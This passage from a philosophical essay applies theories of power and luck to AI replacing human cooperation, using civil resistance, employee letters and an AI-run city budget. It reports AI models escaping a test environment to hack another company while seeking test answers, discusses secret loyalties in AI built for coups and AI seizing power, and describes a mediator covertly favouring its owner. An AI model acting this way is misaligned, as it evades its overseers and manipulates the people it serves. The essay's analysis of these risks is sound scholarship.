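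Arendt's account leaves some room for conflict, since she describes the extreme form of power as "All against One". Still, some familiar cases fit her terms badly. An employer who gets a clerk to work on Sunday by hinting at dismissal uses no weapon, acts alone and does not rely on unquestioning respect. Arendt could answer that his threat works only because many people support the laws and institutions that allow him to dismiss the clerk. That may well be true, but it explains the source of his position without describing its effect on the clerk.

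### What a group can do to outsiders

Arendt knew that people who act in concert can also oppress others, so she doesn't claim that power is always good for everyone it affects. She thought that masters ruled over slaves who outnumbered them because the masters were organised and stood by one another. She also warned that a majority without constitutional limits can suppress a minority's rights without using violence.

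Her view that power gets its legitimacy from people's initial coming together raises a harder problem, because the slaveholders also came together and the slaves had no part in it. A defender of Arendt could reply that the slaveholders had power only among themselves and ruled the slaves by violence, which she thinks is never legitimate. This reply doesn't cover a peaceful majority that outvotes the same minority year after year. Pettit can say more simply that the majority dominates the minority, because nothing checks what it can do to them.

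### Power-with

Later writers can keep both Arendt's insight and the concept of power-over by using a separate term for what people can do together. One such term is "power-with", which Bales, citing Allen, explains as our ability to act with others to achieve shared ends. Allen uses it alongside power-to and power-over, so she can describe cooperation and conflict in the same case. A union has power-with when its members act together, and this may give it some power over the employer. The slaveholders also had power-with, and used it to keep power over the slaves.

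Shared ends matter more to power-with than to power in Arendt's sense. She denied that power is a means to an end, because she thought a group needs power before it can think about means and ends. She also held that the meaning of an action does not depend on victory or defeat. On her account, if the villagers campaign together to save their bus route and lose, they have still had power. Whether they had power-with seems to depend on whether they could have succeeded.

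This difference affects what counts as disempowerment. Bales relates disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over civilisation, to a loss of power-with, but adds that it could also be analysed as society as a whole losing power-over and power-to. If people still met and campaigned while AI systems settled every important question, they would have lost the ability to achieve many of their shared ends but might keep some power in Arendt's sense. The Hannah Arendt Center's *When Power is Lost* describes how, on her view, people can lose the capacity to act together through brutal repression or through a gentle decline of public life into technocratic administration. So people who stopped meeting because the experts' decisions suited them would have lost power in her sense, even if they got everything they wanted.

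## What happens to collective power when AI replaces cooperation

Arendt argues in *On Violence* that no government has ever ruled by violence alone, because somebody has to carry the violence out. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers might change this, because they "would eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pushing a button.

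Arendt had reason to think this might happen soon. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an earlier version of the essay, she quotes a forecast that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". The forecast was wrong by decades, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (2022), Berkowitz applies her passage to AI and drones. He thinks they would greatly help authoritarian regimes that rely on violence rather than political power.

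The passage is about soldiers, but a similar argument applies to tax collectors, clerks and engineers:

1. A ruler needs the cooperation of many people.
2. Those people can withdraw their cooperation, which limits what the ruler can do.
3. AI systems could do their work and would not withdraw.
4. So people's withdrawal would no longer limit the ruler.

Withdrawing cooperation could lose its effect long before AI replaced everyone. Suppose a president needs 700 of his 1,000 soldiers to clear the streets of the capital. If 400 refuse, he fails, because only 600 will obey. If armed drones reduce the number he needs to 500, he succeeds, even though 400 still refuse. If he needs only 50, he can also choose the most loyal.

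### Whether rulers need many people

The American political scientist Gene Sharp based a theory of nonviolent resistance on the first two premises. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that a ruler's power comes from sources outside the ruler, such as other people's labour, skills, property and willingness to punish. A dictator who wants to imprison his critics needs police to find them, guards to hold them and clerks to pay the guards. If enough of these people stop working, he can't imprison anyone.

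Sharp and Arendt differ about people who obey only out of fear. Sharp still counts their obedience as cooperation, which they could withdraw. Arendt contrasts this obedience with the support on which power depends. If robots replaced a frightened guard, Sharp would say the guard had lost a source of power. Arendt might say the guard never had any power, unless he and other guards could act together.

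A ruler also doesn't need everyone equally. The peace researcher Johan Galtung observed that resistance has little direct effect when an oppressor has no use for the people resisting, for example because he wants their land but not their labour. The resisters then need help from people whose cooperation he does depend on. Arendt expects a foreign invader to look for local collaborators, which makes sense if he wants to govern the country but much less if he wants to empty it.

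The first premise is therefore more true of some people than others. A government funded by oil exports may already need its engineers and soldiers far more than its farmers. AI could reduce its need for engineers and soldiers too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the broader claim that relying on human participation helps keep societies in line with what people want.

### Whether people can withdraw

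Arendt describes how National Guardsmen with rifles and bayonets confronted unarmed students in Berkeley. Some Guardsmen fraternised with the students, and one threw down his weapon and shouted that he couldn't stand it any more. His superiors sent him for a psychiatric examination. He withdrew his own cooperation, but one man's refusal doesn't stop an army. Critics of Sharp object that he makes obedience look too much like an individual choice. A soldier who would gladly refuse if his whole unit did may obey because he expects to be the only one refusing, which is the collective action problem again.

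Even so, mass refusal has often worked. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to remove a government or end an occupation. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded in 53% of cases and violent ones in 26%. They attribute the difference mainly to participation. More people can join a boycott than an armed group, and a large and varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the soldiers facing it, which may lead those soldiers to change sides.

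The comparison is observational, and people may choose nonviolence where they already have a good chance of winning. Chenoweth later found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen to about a third since 2010. AI can explain little of this fall, which began long before AI systems could do the work of soldiers or officials. Withdrawing cooperation was therefore already losing some of its effect while rulers still needed people.

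If defections by soldiers are an important reason why nonviolent campaigns succeed, robot soldiers would remove that reason but leave some of the others. Arendt mentions a New York subway train whose doors failed. The passengers refused the transit authorities' request to get off, and the line stopped for four hours, affecting more than 50,000 people. Replacing the driver and station staff with AI would have made no difference, because the line also depended on the passengers' cooperation. A ruler who wants people to pay taxes, send their children to school or leave a train has to win or compel their cooperation as well as his staff's. Robots could compel much of it, but a population that does only what robots enforce would be expensive to govern.

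### Whether AI could do the work without refusing

*AI-enabled coups* (2025) gives the most detailed case for the third premise. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even dictators have depended on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace these people. They describe three dangers. The head of a state or company could openly have systems built to be loyal to him. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve an institution. Or a small group could keep for itself the most capable systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

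The secret loyalties matter especially for Arendt's argument. A general who plans a coup today has to sound out other officers, and any of them might report him. If he could give an army's machines a hidden instruction, he would not need to ask anyone until the coup had begun.

All three dangers depend on systems much more capable than an armed drone. Somebody has to supply fuel, repair damaged machines and decide which orders matter when communications fail. Success on a simulated computer network doesn't show that a system can do this work. If people still do any essential part of it, however small, their refusal could matter as much as a whole regiment's once did.

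One commenter on their report raised a different difficulty. Anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI systems to carry it out and could not easily use people to control them, which would make it easier for the systems to seize power for themselves. The ruler would depend on machines instead of soldiers, and he might understand the machines less well.

He would also depend on whoever made and maintained the machines, and a dispute in 2026 shows that these people can refuse. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Anthropic would not let the US military use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their companies to resist similar pressure, while both companies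 were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

The dispute is evidence that a government wanted fewer limits on its use of AI, but not that AI can yet replace soldiers. It also shows that a single company's refusal is weak when a rival can supply something similar, since the rival may get the contract instead. A soldier who refuses, by contrast, can hope that his comrades will refuse too.

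#### Administrations without officials

Offices may be easier to automate than armies because much of their work is reading documents and authorising payments. In the budget case, the officials who pay out the money could refuse an outrageous order from the system. A city that automated the payments too would save some salaries but lose this check, even if the budget did not immediately change.

Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and considered it the most tyrannical kind of rule because nobody can answer for what is done. But the bureaucracies of her time still had clerks, who could lose a file, warn a family or tell a newspaper even if they weren't responsible for the policy. An automated office might be more honest and treat similar cases more alike, which would help people who now depend on a clerk's mood. But nobody inside it could decide that an order had gone too far, so any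 refusal would depend on rules its designers had built into the software. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that would make AI systems refuse to help with coups.

### The AI employees' letter

Until AI systems can build and maintain their successors, rulers who want to replace other people with AI will need the people who develop it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of these people, employed by competing AI companies, warned together in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that AI capabilities could soon grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As The Decoder explains, they were asking for the ability to slow development, not for a pause.

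The statement had 1,134 signatories on the day it appeared, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A day later it had more than 1,200. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a rough count by Andrew Trask, according to which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The employee totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who don't develop AI, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Several chief scientists and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed.

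In several respects this was acting in concert. People from rival firms came together through speech and began something new, though they disagreed about a good deal. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while his colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Arendt would not have minded the disagreement, since she thought people who act together remain different from one another. She might have minded the anonymous signatures more, because she thought speech shows others who is acting. Anonymous signatures add to the count, but colleagues can't tell from them whom they could rely on next time.

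John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement partly because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. An engineer who worries about the pace of development may say nothing because she thinks her colleagues are content, and they may say nothing for the same reason. After 1,100 people have signed, she knows that many of them are worried, and they know that she knows. That removes one obstacle to further action, though each may still leave the sacrifices to others.

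A group can gain numbers by committing its members to less. The statement's vagueness helped to attract many signatories, but it also drew criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the signatories of soft-pedalling the danger, and compared the opening to engineers praising the better commutes a bridge might bring when experts disagreed about whether it would collapse. thezvi thought the statement was about as explicit as it could be without losing important signatories.

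The employees did not use the power Sharp describes, because nobody threatened to stop work. They addressed the government rather than their employers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the signatories had wanted something their companies opposed. Their bargaining position may not last, either. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Claude models were already writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. If AI research is automated, the signatories' refusal to do it may no longer delay anything.

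#### What followed

In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety called on AI companies to work together to pace development, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei published his own argument for slowing down the same month. On 30 November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a more capable model to improve future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. By December, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had suggested a measure of progress that could help with pacing and agreed to allow some form of embedded outside evaluators.

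Not all of this can be credited to the employees' statement. A week before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this incident had forced the company to pause its training. Anthropic had also argued in June, before the statement, that the world lacked the tools to pace development. According to InfoCom, Anthropic's later delay was meant to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights. The statement may have made some of these steps easier, but calculating Dahl's M requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, which nobody has.

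There is less to report about what the signatories asked for. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Others thought they did not go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Competition law also makes it harder for the companies to slow down together, because it restricts agreements between rivals. In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advised them on how to reduce the legal risk.

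### Losing the practice of acting together

People could also lose collective power while rulers and employers still needed them. If each person gets help, advice and decisions from a machine, people may deal with one another less often. A tenant who asks an AI assistant how to get her flat repaired may receive better advice than her neighbour could give, but she won't find out that her neighbour's flat is damp too. A threat to withhold rent would still work, but the tenants don't know one another well enough to make it, whereas in the first kind of loss they could organise but could be ignored.

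The evidence for this second loss is thin. At the software company He and colleagues studied, people commented on a smaller share of code changes than before, but each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. If the figures cover the same period, the average reviewer was therefore commenting on about 10% more changes. By this crude count, developers had added exchanges with AI without giving up exchanges with each other, though the count doesn't show whether they still discussed anything besides code.

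Research on protest gives some reason to worry about replacing cooperation with AI. Chenoweth suggests that recent movements have done worse partly because they rely on digital tools, which can gather a crowd quickly but don't build the organisation needed for a long campaign. Organising a march by telephone and in person was slow, but the organisers learned who would turn up again. If AI did most of that work, people might assemble more often but be less able to stay together afterwards. The claim about AI is conjecture, and protest and governments have also changed in other ways since 2010.

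Researchers could test this directly by giving an AI assistant to some residents' associations, chosen at random, and not to others. After a year, they would take the assistants away and see which associations could still call a meeting and agree on what to do.

### AI that helps people reach agreement

AI may also make it easier for people to act together. The 500 tenants in the earlier example stayed at home because none of them could be sure enough others would attend the hearing. An AI system could contact all of them in their own languages and ask each to commit to attending only if 199 others did too. Tenants would then no longer risk losing £30 in wages for a hearing that was bound to fail. An energetic neighbour could also organise this, but some buildings don't have one.

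Another obstacle is that people may not know what they agree on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, reports an experiment with a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements of the group's common view, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose which drafts to show the group. The members ranked and criticised those drafts, and the system then revised the winning one in response.

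The experiments had 5,734 participants. In one comparison, a randomly chosen member of each group wrote a statement for the group, and the other members preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, agreement within groups had risen by about 8 percentage points on average. The main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

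A 56% preference is a fairly small advantage, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. But it could serve thousands of groups at once, which no professional could. Its statements also gave weight to dissenters' views, so it did not produce agreement simply by repeating the majority view.

It is less clear that the groups gained power in Arendt's sense. Their members exchanged text with the machine but did not have to speak to one another, so they could end up with a statement they all liked without knowing whom to contact to act on it. Habermas might be more satisfied than Arendt because he values agreement so highly, but even he wants people to reach it by answering one another's reasons. If the members went on to meet and make promises to each other, the machine would have saved them time arguing over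 wording. But if the city council simply collected the statement, it would have learned what the members wanted without their becoming any better able to act together.

The mediator's owner could also misuse it. Participants can't easily check whether a slightly different statement would have suited them better, and AI has proved persuasive in other experiments. A mediator secretly designed to favor its owner's views could nudge many groups in the same direction while each group believed it had reached its own view. Publishing all the drafts and letting groups write rival statements would make this manipulation harder.

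### Whether AI systems can act in concert

*The Digital Gorilla* treats certain AI systems as social actors partly because they can coordinate on a large scale. The claim is about what the systems do and leaves open whether they are conscious. That might be enough for them to count as actors in Weber's or Dahl's accounts of power.

Arendt requires more, because she distinguishes action from behaviour by its ability to interrupt what would otherwise have gone on automatically and predictably. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face surprised their developers, but Nolan reports that they were looking for the answers to a test OpenAI was using to evaluate them. They had therefore found an unexpected way to pursue a goal they had been given. People also work together towards goals that somebody else has set, as employees do every day, and Arendt would not usually call that action either.

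Systems trained by different companies might have more of the plurality she requires than a thousand copies of one model. They could also exchange promises, but a developer can retrain a system overnight, which might leave it unable to keep them. For now, a group of AI agents seems closer to a well-drilled workforce than to a group with power of its own.

This could change if AI systems became able to refuse orders and to count on one another to refuse. A ruler with an army of such machines would again need his army's support, and would have to make concessions to keep it, as de Gaulle did with his generals. The people in the streets would not be part of that bargain unless the machines sided with them.

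## Luck and power when AI decisions turn out well

People who can no longer act together may still get everything they want. In the budget case, the AI system funds the buses and school repairs that the residents want, although their votes and petitions don't affect its decisions. Brian Barry's 1980 essay *Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?* helps describe their position. A person succeeds when she gets the outcome she wants, and Barry argued that some of her success may be due to luck rather than her own efforts.

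Lukes and Haglund quote his definitions. Luck is the probability that someone gets what she wants without trying, and decisiveness is how much that probability rises if she tries. Suppose a woman wants the council to close her street to lorries. If the chance that it will do so is 60% anyway and 80% if she complains, her luck is 0.6 and her decisiveness is 0.2.

Unlike decisiveness, power as Barry defines it doesn't depend on what other people happen to want. An actor has more power the more opposition she could overcome. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier, but not more powerful.

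### Three voters and a machine

Suppose three people decide questions by majority, and two of them vote at random. The third gets her way if at least one of the others votes with her, which happens with probability 3/4. Her vote decides the outcome when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 1/2. With probability 1/4, both of the others vote with her, and she would have gotten her way without voting.

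*Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a draft by the voting theorists Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano, uses the terms in this way. A voter is successful if the result is the one she voted for, and decisive if her vote was also crucial to it. Luck is success without decisiveness, though the draft suggests that "irrelevance" might be a better word. This gives the equation

success = decisiveness + luck,

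which in the example is 3/4 = 1/2 + 1/4.

Under Barry's own wording, the same 3/4 is divided differently. If the third voter stays home and a coin settles any tie, she still gets the result she wants half the time. Her luck is therefore 1/2, and voting adds only 1/4. The two methods differ because the coin would have settled half of the ties in her favor anyway. The later definitions are easier to apply to a vote because they don't require specifying what happens when a voter does nothing.

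Suppose an AI system replaces the vote. Its decisions match the third voter's wishes 95 times in 100, but nothing she does affects them. Her success rises from 0.75 to 0.95, while her decisiveness falls to zero by either method, so all of her success is now luck.

In the original vote, anyone who knew her success could have worked out her decisiveness. If every combination of votes is equally likely, then

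2 × success = 1 + decisiveness,

and 2 × 0.75 is indeed 1 + 0.5. The draft complains that this relation has led some theorists to treat success and decisiveness as one quantity on two scales. It proves that the relation holds for every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. With the AI system they are not, because its decisions usually agree with her wishes. Applied to her success of 0.95, the formula would give her a decisiveness of 0.9, when she has none. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, accordingly require two inputs for any such calculation, the voting rule and how people vote.

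A high success rate can also hide which decisions go wrong. If the voter favours 95 of 100 proposals and the system approves all of them, it matches her wishes 95 times without using any information about her, but it never stops a proposal she opposes. The draft calculates success in passing proposals separately from success in stopping them. In a group of ten that decides by unanimity, a member can always stop a proposal she dislikes, but has only a 1 in 512 chance of passing one she likes if the others vote at random.

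### Systematic luck

Dowding calls a group systematically lucky if it gets what it wants without having to act, because of its position in society. In an interview with Boag, he gives the example of British farmers after the Second World War. They made up about 2% of voters and had no special importance in closely fought constituencies, yet Conservative and Labour governments both often did what they wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so governments had the same interests as the farmers.

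Dowding denies that luck is only chance, though calling a predictable benefit "luck" may sound odd. He thinks most people would consider someone who won $1 million at odds of 1,000 to 1 luckier than someone who won $1,000 at odds of 10 million to 1. The example shows that luck depends on the size of the prize as well as the odds, but not that a benefit which arrives every year is luck in the ordinary sense. It therefore seems best to treat "systematic luck" as a technical term.

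Dowding also applies the term to owners of capital. Governments that want to be re-elected avoid policies that would frighten investors, so the owners rarely need to ask for anything. Dowding proposes that they also have power if they can respond when someone challenges their interests, and that otherwise they were only lucky.

Lukes and Haglund object that owners constrain politicians just by carrying on their ordinary business, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what owners do. They add that countries with a social democratic history, such as those of Scandinavia, distribute income differently from others. Past political choices have therefore affected how much power owners have, and calling the result luck leaves those choices out. Barry also criticised Dowding's account, and Dowding replied in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003) that his definitions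 produced fewer anomalies than Barry's and were a better basis for empirical research.

The dispute resumed in 2021, when Lukes wrote that people under domination often seem to accept it willingly, and that he would usually explain this by power where Dowding appeals to luck. Lukes thinks power can work through inaction and unthinking habit, and across generations. Suppose customers trust a male mechanic over a female engineer only because he is a man. Dowding would call this luck, which the mechanic could then use as a resource. Lukes holds that people who keep such a prejudice going exercise power even if they don't intend to. Dowding answered that these people may deserve blame without having power over the victims of the prejudice, and that Lukes's description overlooks the victims' ability to fight back.

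Neither of them disputes that the mechanic benefits or that the prejudice sustains itself. They disagree mostly about how to describe these facts, but that can still affect what people do about them. For example, an AI system might decide which roads to repair using data from sensors in newer cars. Rich districts have more of these cars, so they would get smoother roads without asking. Dowding would call their residents systematically lucky, while Lukes could say that the system continues an old inequality of power. Dowding told Boag that it matters whether people act to preserve their privilege, because the remedies are different. The city might restrict lobbying if the rich districts had lobbied for the sensors, but if nobody planned the result, it would do better to put sensors on buses.

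### Power without acting

Morriss allowed for passive power, which people have independently of anything they intentionally do. Abizadeh defends this idea, which he calls "elicitory power". He describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess what he wants and do it before he says anything. It would be odd to call the godfather merely lucky, since a gangster who has to plead with his men and bribe them would envy his position. Barry disagreed in his review of Morriss's book, contrasting people who exercise power with "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others".

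A defender of Barry could argue that the godfather can have disobedient henchmen killed, so his power is of the usual active kind even when he doesn't use it. Abizadeh replies with the example of an old godfather who is too weak to leave his bed or punish anyone. His henchmen have served him for so long that they can't imagine doing anything else, so his wishes still determine what they do.

Abizadeh holds that a person has passive power only if the outcome would change with her wishes. He imagines a water system that needs no maintenance during her lifetime. She always gets the clean water she wants, but she would still get water if she wanted kombucha, so she benefits without having passive power.

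This resembles a test associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. *Toward a theory of social power* (Goldman 1972) aims to build a general framework for questions about power. On the simplest version of his account, a person has power over an outcome when it would happen if she wanted it. Abizadeh lists Goldman among the theorists who hold that power must work through actions, so his full account may be narrower. The simple test is still useful because it can give the opposite result to Barry's. Suppose an AI system works out what a woman wants and provides it, whatever she does. She has power on the simple test, because she would get something else if she wanted that instead. Barry would call her lucky, because she gets what she wants without trying and trying would add nothing.

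The test doesn't specify what else changes when her wishes change. Abizadeh describes the owner of a small business who can't leave his region. The government keeps taxes low to stop other small businesses from moving away, so he gets the taxes he wants even though nobody is worried about losing him. Abizadeh thinks the owner has power, because all the owners' wishes would change together. If they came to need better-educated workers, they would all prefer higher taxes and better schools, and the government would raise taxes and improve the schools. But if he alone came to prefer higher taxes, taxes would stay the same. Calling him powerful seems to credit him with power that belongs to the other owners. A resident whose wishes always match her neighbours' would be in a similar position if an AI system watched only the neighbours.

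### Three versions of the budget case

This year's budget contains the same buses and school repairs in all three versions of the case, but the residents' position depends on why the budget suits them. In the original version, the system has its own aims, which happen to fit the residents' wishes. In the tracking version, the system learns what the residents want by observing which services they use and provides it, though nothing obliges it to. In the correctable version, the system has the same aims as in the original, but the residents can overrule any item by majority vote or replace the system, and the officials who pay out the money will obey them.

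Under all of these theories, the residents lack power in the original case. They fail Goldman's test because wishing for a stadium wouldn't produce one. Abizadeh could compare the system to a waterworks that supplies water to someone who wants kombucha. On Barry's view, the residents are lucky. Dowding could call them systematically lucky if the system's decisions keep matching what they want because of how the city set up its government, but not if the match is an accident.

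The theories disagree about the tracking version. The residents pass the simple form of Goldman's test, and they have passive power on Abizadeh's account. If there are four possible budgets and the residents would certainly get whichever they wanted, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives them 2 bits of power over the budget, compared with none in the original case. Barry would still call them lucky. Dowding would probably agree, because his definition of power covers every way that other actors' preferences might differ. If the system is an actor, this includes the possibility that it no longer prefers to give the residents what they want, and then they could do nothing about the budget.

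*A Broad Definition of Agential Power* supports Barry's view here, since its definition requires people to determine the outcome voluntarily. Its example is someone who accidentally falls into a pond and displaces water. His body has the power to displace water, but he doesn't do it as an agent. The residents' wishes affect the budget in a rather similar way, because no resident decides to change it.

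However, tracking can easily become ordinary influence. If the residents learn that the system counts bus tickets, they can get more buses by making extra journeys. Their efforts would then make a difference, so Barry would have to grant them some decisiveness, even though the system had not changed. Dowding's earlier criticism of Morriss can account for this, since he held that people may have a resource they can use only once they realise what it does.

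In the correctable version, the residents have power on Barry's account because they can overcome the system's opposition. They also have votes and officials who obey them, which are the resources Dowding looks for. They may still fail to use these if each leaves the voting to the others. The simple form of Goldman's test needs some care here, because wanting a stadium changes nothing unless it leads enough people to vote for one.

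#### Telling the versions apart

A city couldn't tell which version it has from years of good budgets. It would need to learn what happens when the residents' wishes change but nobody acts, and when the system's aims change and residents try to resist.

| Version | Wishes change, but nobody acts | The system's aims change, and residents resist |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Budget stays the same | Residents fail |
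| Tracking | Budget follows their wishes | Residents fail |
| Correctable | Budget stays the same | Residents succeed |

The city could test whether residents' wishes affect the system's decisions by running a copy of it on data from an imaginary town whose residents want a stadium. Resistance is harder to study with a copy, because its success depends partly on whether real officials would obey the residents. The residents could instead overrule one small decision, such as the colour of the new buses, and see whether the officials pay for the colour the residents chose. This is a mild form of the challenge that Dowding proposes for telling power from luck. It wouldn't prove that the officials would also obey in a serious dispute.

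A researcher who looked only at how well budgets matched wishes could also be misled if residents had come to want what the system already provides. Lukes and Haglund mention the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Residents who have learned that they will never get a stadium may stop wanting one, and their success would rise without any change in the budget. The system could also persuade them to prefer buses, in which case it would be influencing them, and not the other way round. To find evidence of tracking, a researcher should check whether the budget follows when wishes change for some outside reason, such as a new factory bringing in young families who want nurseries.

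### Whether luck is enough

If the results are good and reliable, it may not matter whether people have power or luck. In *Success Versus Decisiveness*, Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2006) defend the importance of success for judging voting rules. According to an earlier draft of the paper, voters seem to have more reason to care about getting the result they voted for than about whether their own vote was crucial.

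A voter in a large city also has very little decisiveness to lose. If 100,000 other people vote at random, her vote settles the result about once in 400 times, and she gets the result she wants only about 50.1% of the time. On this argument, she would be foolish to refuse an AI system that matched her wishes 95% of the time in order to keep a 1 in 400 chance of deciding the result.

But the comparison is unfair to voting. People who vote at random disagree so much that no system could match every voter's wishes 95% of the time. If everyone votes as they wish on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote gives the larger side what it wants. An AI system can't match more people's wishes than that, though it might save people time or better predict which policies would work. The comparison also leaves out that the residents, who could together decide everything by voting, can't decide anything under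 the AI system.

#### Robustness

Luck may also not last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system's decisions match a resident's wishes 95% of the time, but that each year there is a 2% chance that its aims change permanently and the match falls to 50%. An ordinary vote would match her wishes 85% of the time. The system does better at first, but after 13 years its expected match is below 85%. If the residents could replace the system when its aims changed, they could keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the loss.

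This reply depends on how likely a change is. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the system would do better than the vote for about 250 years, which is longer than many constitutions have lasted. Someone who cares only about results should then accept the system. Pettit would still object that the residents depended on its goodwill throughout. In practice, people might also struggle to know that the chance was as low as 0.1%, because 30 good years in a row would be quite likely even if it were 2%.

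#### Responsibility

Another reply is that people who have only luck aren't responsible for what their city does. Suppose the residents want to close a shelter for homeless people, and the budget closes it. In the original case, the system would have closed it whatever they wanted, so they may deserve criticism for their wish but not for the closure. In the correctable version, they could have kept the shelter open and are responsible for not doing so.

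The tracking version, where the shelter closed because the residents wanted it to, though nobody asked for this, is less clear. Abizadeh argues that people can deserve blame for wishes as well as actions, as when we resent someone who enjoys another person's pain. So the residents may deserve some blame for the closure. But he suggests that it might be wrong for the state to punish people in their position, because they made no choice. A defender of luck could welcome freeing the residents from having to answer for the decision. But people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to find out whom it will hurt, and residents who never have to vote on the shelter may not learn who sleeps there.

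#### Deciding for oneself

People may also value making a decision themselves, apart from what is decided. A woman who wants to choose her own husband doesn't get what she wants if a matchmaker picks the man she would have chosen. If residents want the buses and also want to make that choice themselves, the tracking system can satisfy only the first wish. Counting the second wish would lower its success rate below 95%.

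Taking part in a decision can also change what people want. The residents might prefer buses until a nurse tells a public meeting that the nearest clinic is turning patients away. Without the meeting, they go on wanting buses and the system goes on providing them, even though they would have wanted something else after hearing the nurse. A better system might predict this change, but it would then have to act against their current wishes, and they would have no way to tell whether its prediction was right.

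Still, not every decision is worth making oneself. Few people want to vote on the pressure in the water pipes, and a resident with two jobs may be glad to leave the whole budget to a system that gets it right. Under the correctable version, residents can leave the system alone for years and still overrule it when they want to. The drawback is that they will sometimes overrule it when it is right. If they do this often and the system is very reliable, they will get worse results than they would have got by luck.

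## How people can lose power when nobody exercises power over them

The claims handlers in the strike case seem to have lost power, but it is hard to say who took it from them. If power is an observable effect of one actor on another, people should lose it only when somebody does something to them. Yet nobody has threatened or dismissed the claims handlers, and the software firm whose system could replace them may not have the connection to them that Dahl requires for a power relation.

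We can explain how the handlers lost power by looking at how much power they have over the company, rather than at who has power over them. In Dahl's terms, the handlers are A, the company is B, and the response A wants from B is a pay rise.

### The strike case in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a pay rise is 0.2 if the union makes no threat and 0.7 if it threatens to stop work. Dahl's M, the difference the threat makes, is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Then the software firm releases its system. In the original case the company stops responding to threats altogether, but suppose here that it would still pay a little to avoid a day's interruption, so a threat raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.25. M is now 0.05, so the union has lost nine tenths of its power over the company's decisions about pay, though nobody has threatened the workers.

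Dahl's approach can account for this loss because it treats power as a relation, which can change when either side's circumstances change. The only garage in a village loses some of its power over local drivers when another opens nearby, even if the two owners never meet.

The union has the same members and the same legal right to strike, but inferring from these resources that it is as powerful as before would be the vehicle fallacy. In Morriss's terms, the handlers still have the ableness to stop work together but have lost the ableness to win a pay rise by doing so. They have arguably lost the ability to win one too, since it is now normal for any insurer to be able to install a substitute within a day.

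The company may also have gained power over the handlers, because it could credibly threaten to replace them unless they accepted lower pay. But suppose a law banned insurers from dismissing staff to replace them with AI, yet allowed insurers to use AI during a strike. The company could not make that threat, but a strike would still achieve almost nothing. People can therefore lose power over someone even if that person gains no power over them.

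M may also miss part of the loss. It compares making a threat with not making one, so it leaves out what people receive without a threat because they could have made one. A company that fears a strike may raise pay before anyone threatens one, so some of the original 0.2 chance of a raise without a threat may have been due to the union's unused power. If the company stops worrying, that chance might fall to 0.05, while a threat still brings it to 0.25. M is then 0.2, four times the earlier figure of 0.05, even though the handlers' chances are no better with a threat and worse without one.

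### When institutions no longer need people

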